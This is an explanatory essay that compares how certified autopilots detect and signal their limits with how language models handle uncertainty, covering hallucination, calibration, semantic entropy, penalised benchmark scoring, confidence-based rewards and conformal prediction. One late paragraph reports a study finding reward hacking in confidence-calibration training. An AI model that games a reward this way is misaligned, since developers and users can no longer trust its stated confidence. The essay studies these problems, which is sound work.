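# Can generative AI signal its own uncertainty and stay within set limits, as a certified autopilot does?

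## What a certified autopilot does at its limits, and what a language model does

An autopilot steers an aircraft along a path its pilots have selected. On an airliner it is part of a larger flight guidance system, which can also control engine thrust and show the pilots steering cues while they fly by hand. Before an airliner type enters service, an aviation authority must certify its design. In the United States, the manufacturer must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the aircraft and its systems, including the autopilot, meet written airworthiness standards.

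A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers adjust billions of numerical settings until the program is good at predicting what comes next in a huge collection of documents, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Chatbots use these models, and so do tools that write software or summarise documents. Generative AI is a broader term that also includes programs that produce images, sound and video.

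People who use either system have to decide how closely to watch it. Regulators specify in some detail what must happen when a certified autopilot nears its limits. A language model has no such prescribed behavior by default, and it can give a wrong answer in the same fluent tone as a right one. People disagree about whether engineers can make language models handle their limits as reliably as autopilots do.

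### Operating envelope and design domain

A system's operating envelope is the range of conditions in which its maker has shown that it works and an authority has approved its use. An aircraft's envelope, for example, includes a minimum speed, below which the wing stalls (loses lift), and a maximum speed, above which the aircraft is flying faster than its designers built it to fly.

The envelope also covers weather and equipment failures. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2016), an advisory circular on complying with the autopilot rule, sorts these conditions into three groups. Normal conditions include light to moderate turbulence with every system working. Rare normal conditions include severe turbulence, wind shear and ice that builds up more on one side than the other. Non-normal conditions include an engine failure or a large fuel imbalance. The system should behave safely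 and predictably in all of them, and where it cannot, the manufacturer should put a limitation in the flight manual. The FAA acknowledges that its lists are only examples and that the sorting will always involve some subjectivity, so the limits of the envelope are not completely precise.

An operational design domain (ODD) is a written description of the conditions in which designers intend an automated function to work properly. The term comes from automated driving, where an ODD might cover road types, speeds and weather. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes applying it to AI systems in general. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) calls the ODD a key instrument in several regulatory frameworks but says that defining one remains difficult. An ODD records what the designers intend, and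 it becomes an envelope only after tests and an approval.

### The US rule for autopilots

The rule for airliners is *Flight guidance system*, section 25.1329 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 25.1329). The FAA's copy dates the wording to May 2006, and the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition, lists the same text as current in June 2026.

Paragraph (h) deals with speed. The manufacturer must provide a means of keeping the aircraft from straying more than an acceptable margin outside its normal speed range. If the aircraft strays anyway, something must prevent the system from guiding it to an unsafe speed. The reason lies in the older fleet. According to the FAA circular, many existing systems have no such protection, and some stay engaged until the aircraft has slowed to a stall. The circular accepts three designs:

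- The system detects the condition, alerts the crew and corrects the speed itself, or gives the pilots guidance to do so.
- The system detects the condition, alerts the crew and disengages.
- The system detects the condition, alerts the crew and stays engaged in the same mode without protecting the speed.

All three start with detection and an alert, but they differ in who then has to correct the speed. A manufacturer that relies on the alert alone should show that the alert comes early enough for the pilots to act. With the flaps set for landing, the FAA has accepted a low-speed alert and a switch to speed protection at about 1.13 times the reference stall speed. At high speed, an autopilot holding an assigned altitude may leave that altitude and climb to lose speed once the aircraft exceeds its maximum operating speed by, for example, 6 knots.

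Paragraph (i) is about crews who misread what the automation is doing. The flight deck must show the current mode of operation, any armed mode (one that will take over when its condition is met), and every transition or reversion from one mode to another. The position of the selector switch does not count as an indication, presumably because the system may have changed mode since the pilot set the switch. Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, describes the confusion in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026): "You're not sure who's in control." According to the FAA circular, experience in service has shown that crews under a high workload can miss a mode change even when it is displayed, and the manufacturer should add an alert where that would be dangerous.

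Under paragraph (j), each pilot must get a timely visual and auditory warning after the autopilot disengages, distinct from all other cockpit warnings. This applies whether the pilot or the system disengaged it, since in either case somebody must take manual control at once. The sound should continue until a pilot silences it, for instance by pressing the disengagement button or re-engaging the autopilot.

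A warning at the moment of disengagement can come too late. Suppose ice has formed on one wing and the autopilot is using nearly all its available control force to hold the aircraft level. The flight looks calm to the crew, so if the autopilot then disengages, the aircraft rolls and takes them by surprise. The FAA circular therefore recommends an alert while the autopilot is still in control, which it calls "bark before bite". Paragraphs (d) and (e) of the rule itself limit how much disengagement may disturb the aircraft. In normal conditions the disturbance may be no more than minor, and in worse conditions it must not require exceptional piloting skill, alertness or strength.

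A pilot must also be able to take control from the autopilot. Paragraph (a) requires a quick disengagement control on both control wheels, within reach of each pilot's hand. Under paragraph (l), the autopilot may not create a hazard when a pilot pulls against it without switching it off. It is usually designed to disengage when the force is large enough to show intent, which on some aircraft types means 25 pounds at the column.

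All of this depends on the system detecting that something is wrong, which it does largely by comparing measurements. AVweb's *Autopilot Automation* describes how Garmin's GFC700, an autopilot for smaller aircraft, does this. Two separate paths compare the incoming flight data, two more monitor the motors that move the controls, and two processor boards check the results. If one channel fails, the pilot gets a warning message, and the autopilot may or may not disconnect. On Air France flight 447, ice intermittently blocked the airspeed probes, the readings disagreed and the autopilot disconnected (Sherry, 2025).

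A blocked probe is a failure mode, a specific way in which a system stops doing what its users require. Designers can list such failure modes in advance and give the system a second measurement to compare with the first. If the two disagree, a circuit or a few lines of code can flag the fault without any understanding of the weather.

### Warning, caution and advisory

An alert in aviation is a standardised signal to the crew of an abnormal condition. A companion rule, 14 CFR 25.1322, sets three levels of alert, which the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* defines by how soon the crew must notice the condition and how soon it must act. A warning requires immediate awareness and an immediate response. A caution also requires immediate awareness, but the response can come later. An advisory requires awareness and may require a later response. Warnings are red, cautions are amber or yellow,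 and advisories can be any colour except red or green. Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses. Loss of the autopilot triggers a warning, while loss of the automatic thrust control triggers a caution.

The alert must also help the crew identify the condition and work out what to do, and it must disappear when the condition ends. Such an alert has a fixed meaning, and the crew has trained for it.

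The same rule requires manufacturers to limit unnecessary alerts. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010) distinguishes false alerts, caused by a fault in the alerting system, from nuisance alerts, which occur when the system is working as designed but are inappropriate or unnecessary. Both add to the crew's workload and reduce its confidence in the system, so pilots may ignore a real alert. The rule also requires a way for pilots to silence an alert caused by a fault, but they must not be able to do so by accident or habit, and the flight deck must clearly show that the alert is off.

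In its guidance on alerting, the FAA also asks manufacturers to look for any single failure that would disable both a function and its alert. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. It matters for language models because the obvious source of a warning about a model's answer is the model that produced it.

### How a language model arrives at a wrong answer

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lecture slides from Bryn Mawr College (2025) describe text generation as two steps. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and then draws one token from that distribution. It adds the token to the text and repeats both steps. Given the words "So long and thanks for", a model might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and smaller probabilities to other words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky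 and Martin, 2026), the standard textbook on the subject, also describes generation as repeated next-token prediction.

A language model answers a question the same way it continues any other text, by predicting the next token. *Transformers and Large Language Models*, a set of Stanford teaching slides, gives the example of a model that receives the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by a cue for the answer. "Charles" is a likely next token, and after "Charles" the most probable continuation is "Darwin". The answer is correct because the training text made those words likely.

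The procedure is the same when the training text doesn't help. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open-source model at the time, for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

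No fault condition arose in any of the three attempts. Each time, the program computed its probabilities, drew its tokens and stopped, as it does when the answer is right. A date is a well-formed answer to a question about a birthday, and no step in the program checks that date against a register of births. The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a component can no longer function as intended. Whether the model failed under that definition is debatable, although a person who relied on the date would certainly say it did.

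Token probabilities carry some information that could be used for warnings, but they measure how likely a particular wording is. A true statement that can be phrased in many ways may therefore have a low probability in each phrasing.

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test of five open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model received 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one without the main subject, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The incomplete form roughly matches the situation of an autopilot that has lost its airspeed reading, since an input the task depends on is missing. The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer in 33.7% of these cases. When they did answer, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions.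 They stated an assumption or mentioned the missing information in only 27 of their 471 answers to incomplete questions.

Across both forms, 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Treated as an alert, hedging missed three errors in four and also gave false alarms, since 36% of the hedged answers were right. The experiment did produce some real fault conditions. Four calls ended in a server error, and four replies reached the length limit without returning any text. But the wrong answers, about 520 as calculated from the published percentages, arrived as ordinary text. The researchers could not use token probabilities instead, because the cloud service left those fields empty on every call.

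These figures have limits. The five models are not the strongest available, three of them ran at their lowest reasoning setting, and the standing instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged hedging. Hallucinations have also become less common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). That is an improvement, but it doesn't show whether the remaining errors are any easier to spot.

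### Calibration and abstention

An uncertainty signal is any output or measurement that indicates how likely an answer is to be wrong. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right. Suppose a model gives ten answers and states 90% confidence in each. With good calibration about nine should be right. If only six are, then

stated confidence − share right = 90% − 60% = 30 percentage points,

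and the model is overconfident by that amount. Ten answers are a small sample, of course. If each answer really had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, six or fewer correct would still turn up about once in eighty such batches. A serious measurement therefore needs many answers at each level of confidence.

A well-calibrated model can still fail to show users which answers to check. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time could state 60% confidence in every answer. Its calibration gap would be zero, but its confidence would not help the user find the wrong answers. A useful signal must also separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC, a common measure of this, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer shows more uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The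 hedges that Sadi and colleagues coded had an AUROC of 0.56.

Abstention means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", instead of guessing. It is the nearest thing a language model has to an autopilot's disengagement, and it has a similar drawback. Sadi and colleagues measure it by coverage (the share of questions a model answers) and selective risk (the error rate among those answers). A model could avoid all errors by declining every question, just as an autopilot could avoid flying badly by disengaging at the first gust, so a low selective risk means little if the coverage is unknown.

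### The two systems side by side

| | Certified autopilot | Language model by default |
|---|---|---|
| Defined conditions | A speed range, weather and failure states; limitations in the flight manual | Almost any text a user enters; no approved list of tasks |
| Detection of a limit | Measured values against set thresholds; comparison of duplicate sensors | No check of the answer against the facts; token probabilities describe wording |
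| Form of the signal | Mode display; warning, caution or advisory with a fixed meaning | Optional phrases inside the answer, with no fixed meaning |
| Handover | Distinct warning, limited disturbance, disengagement control for each pilot | No defined moment; the user has to notice the error |

In the right-hand column, "by default" means without the instructions, filters and checks that a company deploying the model can add. The left-hand column describes what the current rule and its guidance call for, but certified automation has still had accidents when handing control back to pilots.

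The table also shows that the comparison involves two questions, whether a model can signal its limits, as the autopilot does under paragraphs (i) and (j), and whether it can stay within them, which paragraph (h) covers. A system can do one without the other. An airline's booking assistant might mark its legal advice as uncertain but still give it, even though legal advice is out of scope. Another assistant might answer only questions about baggage but give wrong answers with confidence.

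There are four competing views on whether engineering can supply what is missing. Kalai and colleagues attribute the problem to training and evaluation that reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty, so developers could train a model to report its own uncertainty by changing what they reward. A second view is that a general-purpose model has no operating envelope to stay within. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* similarly observes that no standard method exists for assuring a "generic" vehicle across all domains. *Assured Autonomy* (2025) represents a third view, that the boundary must lie outside the model, in mechanisms that engineers can verify separately. The fourth view is that the autopilot is the wrong standard, because it does a narrow job with measurable limits and a language model does not.

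## The view that a model can be trained to report its own uncertainty

Better training can supply the missing warning only if the model contains usable information about which of its answers are likely to be wrong and developers have a way to get that information into the output. The best-known work on the first condition dates from 2022 to 2024. On the second, Kalai and colleagues explain why models guess even when the information is there, and other groups have since trained models with rewards that penalize wrong guesses. A statistical technique called conformal prediction can then turn an uncertainty score into an alert with a stated error rate.

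### Signals already in the model

Token probabilities depend on how an answer is worded, so Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave the model lettered options. In one example, the question is who was the first president of the United States, and the options are (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington and (C) Michael Jackson. Since the answer is a single letter, the probability of the token "B" is also the probability the model assigns to Washington.

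A team at the AI company Anthropic tested models of four sizes, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts), on large collections of exam-style questions. The largest models were well calibrated. Calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt. It also depended on the question format. Accuracy and calibration both fell significantly when the researchers replaced one of the options with "none of the above".

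Most questions people ask a chatbot come without a list of options. For these, Kadavath and colleagues first had the model answer the question. A second prompt then showed it the question with the proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. The probability of the token "true", which they call P(True), is the confidence score. The second prompt turns an open question into a choice between two options, the format in which the probabilities had proved reliable.

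P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones on trivia, arithmetic, word problems and short programs. Keeping only the answers with a P(True) above 0.5 raised the share that were correct. The score improved further when the second prompt also listed several other answers the model had given to the same question. But the models tended to overestimate how plausible their own answers were, and calibration was weaker when the prompt contained no solved examples. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares self-checks of this kind with plain likelihood scores. Its review of earlier work notes that the reliability of a model's reported confidence depends strongly on the prompt and on how researchers extract the number.

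A third method produces a score before the model has answered. Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. The target for each question was the share of the model's sampled answers that were right, so a question it got right in 12 of 20 attempts had a target of 0.6. After training on trivia alone, the score was still a good guide to which mathematics, coding and story-completion questions the model could answer. It also rose when the prompt included a source text with relevant facts. On the unfamiliar tasks, however, the score was poorly calibrated, so it was useful for ranking questions but could not be read as a percentage.

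P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for any model. To test this, the researchers compared two models of roughly equal ability trained on different text. Each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's. The effect was small, but it suggests that P(IK) partly reflects what the particular model knows.

Kalai and colleagues attribute a text predictor's calibration to the first stage of training, in which the model learns to give high probability to text that occurs. If its probabilities were too high for a whole group of statements, scaling them down would improve its predictions, so training tends to remove that kind of error. Calibration often gets worse in the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Kalai and colleagues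 reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterwards.

The damage is partly reversible. Kadavath and colleagues found that their models also looked miscalibrated after reinforcement learning from human ratings. They then adjusted the temperature, a number that divides the model's raw scores before the program converts them into probabilities. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the options. This adjustment alone made the models fairly well calibrated again on several tests. This favours the training view, because it means the later training had distorted the information without erasing it.

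### Semantic entropy

If a model has no basis for an answer, it is likely to give different answers when asked again, as DeepSeek-V3 did with the three birthdays. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measurement. It has three steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times, with only the random draw of tokens varying. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers.
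2. A language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer to a question about the capital of France.
3. A program computes the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread over different meanings.

With p₁, p₂ and so on as the shares of the answers in each group, the formula is

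entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

Suppose that a model says ten times when a certain bridge opened. Six answers mean 1932, three mean 1934 and one means 1930. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and

entropy = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10 or about 2.30 nats, and ten answers with the same meaning would give zero. DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays each form their own group, so their entropy is ln 3, or about 1.10 nats, the maximum for three answers. That score would have justified an alert from a monitor that computed it.

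The example uses what Farquhar and colleagues call discrete semantic entropy, which needs only the text of the answers. Their standard version weights each group by token probabilities. The two performed about equally well, so the discrete version is a useful alternative for commercial services, some of which do not release the probabilities.

The researchers tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real search queries and simple mathematics. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, where 0.5 is chance. P(True) scored 0.698, and entropy computed without grouping the wordings scored 0.691. A classifier trained on examples of right and wrong answers scored 0.687, and did worse when the new questions came from a different collection. Semantic entropy needs no such examples, which matters if the warning has to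 work on questions nobody anticipated.

Farquhar and colleagues also applied semantic entropy to longer texts. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-documented people, split the texts into 150 factual claims, and generated questions that each claim would answer. Semantic entropy again separated true from false claims better than the alternatives, though P(True) did slightly better, but only after the researchers had discarded the most suspicious 20% of the claims.

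The models in these tests are now old, and P(True) improved with model size, so the ranking of the methods may have changed. The grouping step also makes mistakes. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these in separate groups and reported uncertainty about an answer that was right each time, which in aviation terms is a nuisance alert. The method also takes a lot of computation, since each question requires ten extra answers plus the comparisons between them.

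A larger problem is the error that repeats. If a misconception was common in the training text, the model may give the same wrong answer ten times out of ten. There is then one group with a share of 1, and

entropy = −(1 × ln 1) = 0,

which is the score of a model that is right every time. Farquhar and colleagues are explicit about this. They claim to detect only confabulations, meaning wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, and they say that the method does not help when a model is systematically wrong. An autopilot that compares two airspeed readings has the same weakness if both probes are off by the same amount. Ten answers from one model all depend on the same training, so a fault in that training is a common-mode failure. A developer who wants to catch such errors has to compare the answer with something outside the model.

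### Grading that rewards a guess

If the model contains these signals, it is odd that it rarely uses them to decline a question. Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability q of being right has an expected score of q, so guessing is better than leaving a blank whenever q is above zero. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

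Developers compare models on published tests called benchmarks, and nearly all work like that exam. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones. Nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but under its grading instructions an admission of ignorance may still score below a fair answer that contains a falsehood. A developer who chooses between two versions of a model by benchmark score will therefore tend to pick the one that guesses.

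Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and to put the rule in the question. The instruction tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. The expected score for answering is then

q × 1 − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t).

Since 1 − t is positive, the result is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. A model that maximises its expected score will therefore answer when its chance of being right is above the threshold and abstain when it is below the threshold. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 (the 2025 paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3) and 9 points for t = 0.9. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by answering at t = 0.75. At t = 0.9 it would lose 1 point on average by answering, so it should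 abstain.

OpenAI's own results on SimpleQA, a test of short questions about obscure facts, show how much the rule matters. In OpenAI's account of the research, Kalai and colleagues report that gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions and the older o4-mini on 1%. The news outlet Republic World (2025) reports an error rate of 75% for o4-mini and an accuracy of 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. By subtraction, o4-mini's accuracy was 24% and gpt-5-thinking-mini's error rate was 26%. The scores with penalties are calculated from these figures using the formula.

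| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| No answer | 1 | 52 |
| Score without a penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score at t = 0.5 | −51 | −4 |
| Score at t = 0.75 | −201 | −56 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on a conventional leaderboard, although it makes almost three times as many errors as the newer model. Even the mildest penalty for errors reverses the order. The newer model was still wrong in 26 of the 48 cases it answered (about 54%), and at both thresholds it would have scored higher by declining every question. The two models differ in more than their willingness to abstain, so the comparison illustrates the scoring problem but does not measure the effect of fixing it.

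Kalai and colleagues want the penalty for wrong answers added to established benchmarks, because a few extra hallucination tests would have little effect while many more tests reward guessing. They also want each question to state its confidence threshold. If the threshold is hidden, the size of the penalty determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher, so neither can be called better overall. If it is stated, one model can do well at every threshold. An auditor could then check the model by comparing its accuracy and error rates at different thresholds, without interpreting phrases such as "I think". Some examinations for people have long used stated penalties for wrong answers, including India's JEE and, in earlier years, the American SAT.

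The derivation assumes that the model has a reasonable estimate of q, and the penalty cannot provide one where the model has no relevant information. The scheme also works best for short factual questions. Grading a biography as right, wrong or "I don't know" is crude if, say, one of its twenty claims is false. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that some errors depend on context outside the prompt, such as when a user who asks about phones means landlines.

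They also separate the errors that better grading could prevent from those that arise earlier. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, argue that the first stage of training makes some errors unavoidable for facts that the training text doesn't repeat, such as one-off details, but not for regular patterns such as grammar. The 2025 paper gives a counterexample to the claim that hallucinations are inevitable in any model. A program with a database of questions and a calculator could answer what it covers and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be far narrower than the chatbots people use.

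### A reward for accurate confidence

Benchmarks influence training indirectly, through the choices developers make. The reward in reinforcement learning acts on the model directly, and for models that reason step by step before answering it usually has the same flaw: 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed it. Their model gives an answer and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

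reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score, a measure that weather forecasters have used since the 1950s. A correct answer with full confidence earns 1 point, a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

Suppose the answer has a true probability p of being correct. The expected reward is

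p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

In the last form, the term (q − p)² is never negative, so for a given answer the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence is honest, meaning q equals p. With p = 0.6, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, stating 0.9 earns 0.27, and stating 1 earns 0.20. An honest report earns p² on average, which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

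The second property is easy to lose. If a developer rewards calibration alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Adding a point for correct answers removes this loophole for the Brier score but not for every scoring rule. With the logarithmic score, another common choice, an honest report on an answer with an even chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − ln 2, or about −0.19, which is less than the 0 a model would get for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that combining the two rewards works as long as the scoring rule is bounded, because the bonus for a correct answer can then outweigh the penalty for poor calibration.

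They tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. The training questions came from HotpotQA, a collection in which the answer requires facts from two different paragraphs. For a third of the questions they removed one of those paragraphs, and for another third they removed both, so the model often lacked what it needed. To measure calibration they sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, a figure known as the expected calibration error. The results for new questions were as follows:

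| Test questions | Reward in training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | With confidence term | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Six other collections | Right or wrong | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Six other collections | With confidence term | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

In both rows for the conventional reward, the accuracy and the calibration error add up to about 100%, as they would for a model that claims near-total confidence in every answer. The AUROC of 0.50 means that the model's confidence was no help in finding its errors. On HotpotQA, the new reward removed almost all of the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. This comparison is the best single piece of evidence for the training view, because the two models started from the same base and differed mainly in what the developers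 rewarded.

The model also wrote an analysis of its own uncertainty before it stated a number, but this explained little of the gain. Prompting the conventionally trained model to write such an analysis reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

The gains were smaller outside the training material. On the six other collections, which ranged from trivia to graduate-level science, the calibration error was still 0.21. If that error were all overconfidence, answers with a stated confidence of 80% would be right about 59% of the time. Damani and colleagues call the remaining error high in absolute terms and say the model may assign high confidence to several contradictory answers. Even on HotpotQA, where calibration was nearly perfect, the AUROC was 0.69, so ranking answers by confidence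 would still leave many errors mixed in with the correct answers.

A second experiment, on mathematics, reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with accuracy almost unchanged. Adding a short round of training on written examples of uncertainty analysis reduced the error to 0.08, but accuracy on other subjects dropped from 50.9% to 43.8%. Developers who sell one model for many purposes would probably hesitate to accept that tradeoff.

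### Confidence targets and other recent training methods

Damani and colleagues let the user or another program decide what to do with a stated confidence of, say, 0.7. Others have tried to train a single model on the rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, with the threshold in the prompt and the penalty in the reward. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a failed first attempt, which used a random threshold for each question during training. Afterwards the model declined about as many questions at a low threshold as at a high one.

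He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the cause to the arithmetic of the training method. The standard algorithm samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of their spread. In a group of four right and four wrong answers, the rewards are +1 and −1 at a threshold of 0.5, and +1 and −9 at 0.9. Subtracting the average leaves ±1 in the first case and ±5 in the second. The standard deviations are also 1 and 5, so dividing by them leaves ±1 in both cases, and the heavier penalty has no effect on the model. Only groups that mix right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve some of the difference, and such groups were rare.

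He and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of TikTok's owner, dropped the division, as Damani and colleagues had done in their own training. The penalty then grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1, so a few questions with very high thresholds can dominate the training. To prevent this, the researchers multiplied all the rewards for a question by a positive factor that shrinks at high thresholds. Because the factor is the same for every reward on a question, it does not change whether answering or abstaining has the higher expected value. They left the factor out at first, so that the model received the full signal, and phased it in as training went on.

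With these changes, a model with 4 billion parameters responded to the target in the prompt. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with the earlier methods hardly changed. This is an advance on the 2025 attempt, since a user can now make the model more cautious by changing one number. But the target does not yet match the model's actual accuracy, which was about 81% at a target of 90%. He and colleagues describe the link between target and accuracy as a property of an ideal model, not a guarantee.

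Several other groups have worked on the confidence a model states in words or numbers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that on programming tasks, stated confidence clusters on the same few values for correct and incorrect answers, even after calibration training. It instead derives confidence from the model's output probabilities, much as Kadavath and colleagues did in 2022. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the problem to which confidence values the model tends to state before reinforcement learning. The algorithm can only reward answers the model produces, so a model that almost never states 40% gets almost no practice at using that value. Training on suitable confidence values before reinforcement learning improved the results of all five methods in the study across 16 benchmarks, without reducing accuracy.

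*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) instead uses separate training signals for the answer and the confidence, and reports better calibration with equal or better accuracy on Llama and Qwen models. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier score but also uses the confidence that the model expresses while reasoning. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), however, studies rewards in which the bonus for a correct answer depends on the stated confidence, and finds reward hacking on practical datasets, meaning that training raised the reward in ways the designers had not intended. A proof that honest reports maximise a reward applies only to that reward, and it does not show that training will reach the maximum.

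Companies have disclosed more about the behaviour they want than about how they train for it. According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, states that it is better to express uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give a confident answer that may be wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* reports that the company wants future models to use outside tools, ask for help or stop when they are unsure. The rise in abstentions from o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini is consistent with such a policy. However, most experiments with published rewards and results used open models with between 4 and 30 billion parameters, and it is not yet known whether the same rewards work as well in the much larger systems that companies sell.

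### Conformal prediction

An uncertainty score can trigger an alert only once someone sets a threshold. Aviation authorities can base theirs on a physical quantity such as stall speed, but a semantic entropy of 0.90 nats has no such meaning by itself. Conformal prediction, a theory that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed over several decades, uses past cases to set the threshold so that the error rate is known in advance. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), it requires no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data. The developer therefore doesn't need to know how the language model works and can use even a badly calibrated score.

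The most common version starts with a calibration set of n questions with known answers that played no part in training. For each question, a program computes a score that is high when the correct answer looked unlikely to the model, for example 1 minus the probability of the correct option. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate α and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position

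k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For a new question, the system then returns every option whose score is at or below the threshold. This set contains the correct option with a probability of at least 1 − α.

With 99 calibration questions and an error rate of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. Suppose the 90th lowest score is 0.8. The system then keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. If a model gives four options the probabilities 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, only the first remains, and the system can present it as the answer. If the probabilities are 0.40, 0.30, 0.22 and 0.08, three options remain. A set of more than one option signals uncertainty, and a developer could use it to trigger an alert.

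The proof is a short argument about ranks. If the new question comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to occupy any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 in 100 chance of being among the lowest 90. This argument doesn't depend on how the model works or on the shape of the score's distribution. The same guarantee therefore holds for weak and strong models, but a weak model will return larger sets.

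Free-form answers have no short list of options, but the same reasoning can limit the probability of a missed alert to a chosen level, α. The developer collects n answers known to be wrong, computes an uncertainty score for each, and ranks the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position α(n + 1), rounded down, and the system flags every answer at or above it. A new wrong answer from the same source then has at most probability α of going unflagged. With 99 wrong answers and a limit of 10%, the threshold is the tenth lowest score.

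This limit does not apply to false alarms. Conformal prediction cannot add information that the score lacks, so a poor score shows up as a large number of false alarms. Suppose the score is semantic entropy and ten of the 99 wrong answers are consistent errors, with an entropy of zero. The tenth lowest score is then zero, so the system has to flag everything, including every correct answer. Hedging has the same problem. Most of the wrong answers in the test by Sadi and colleagues carried no hedge, so a system that used hedging as its score would have to flag every answer to miss no more than 10% of errors.

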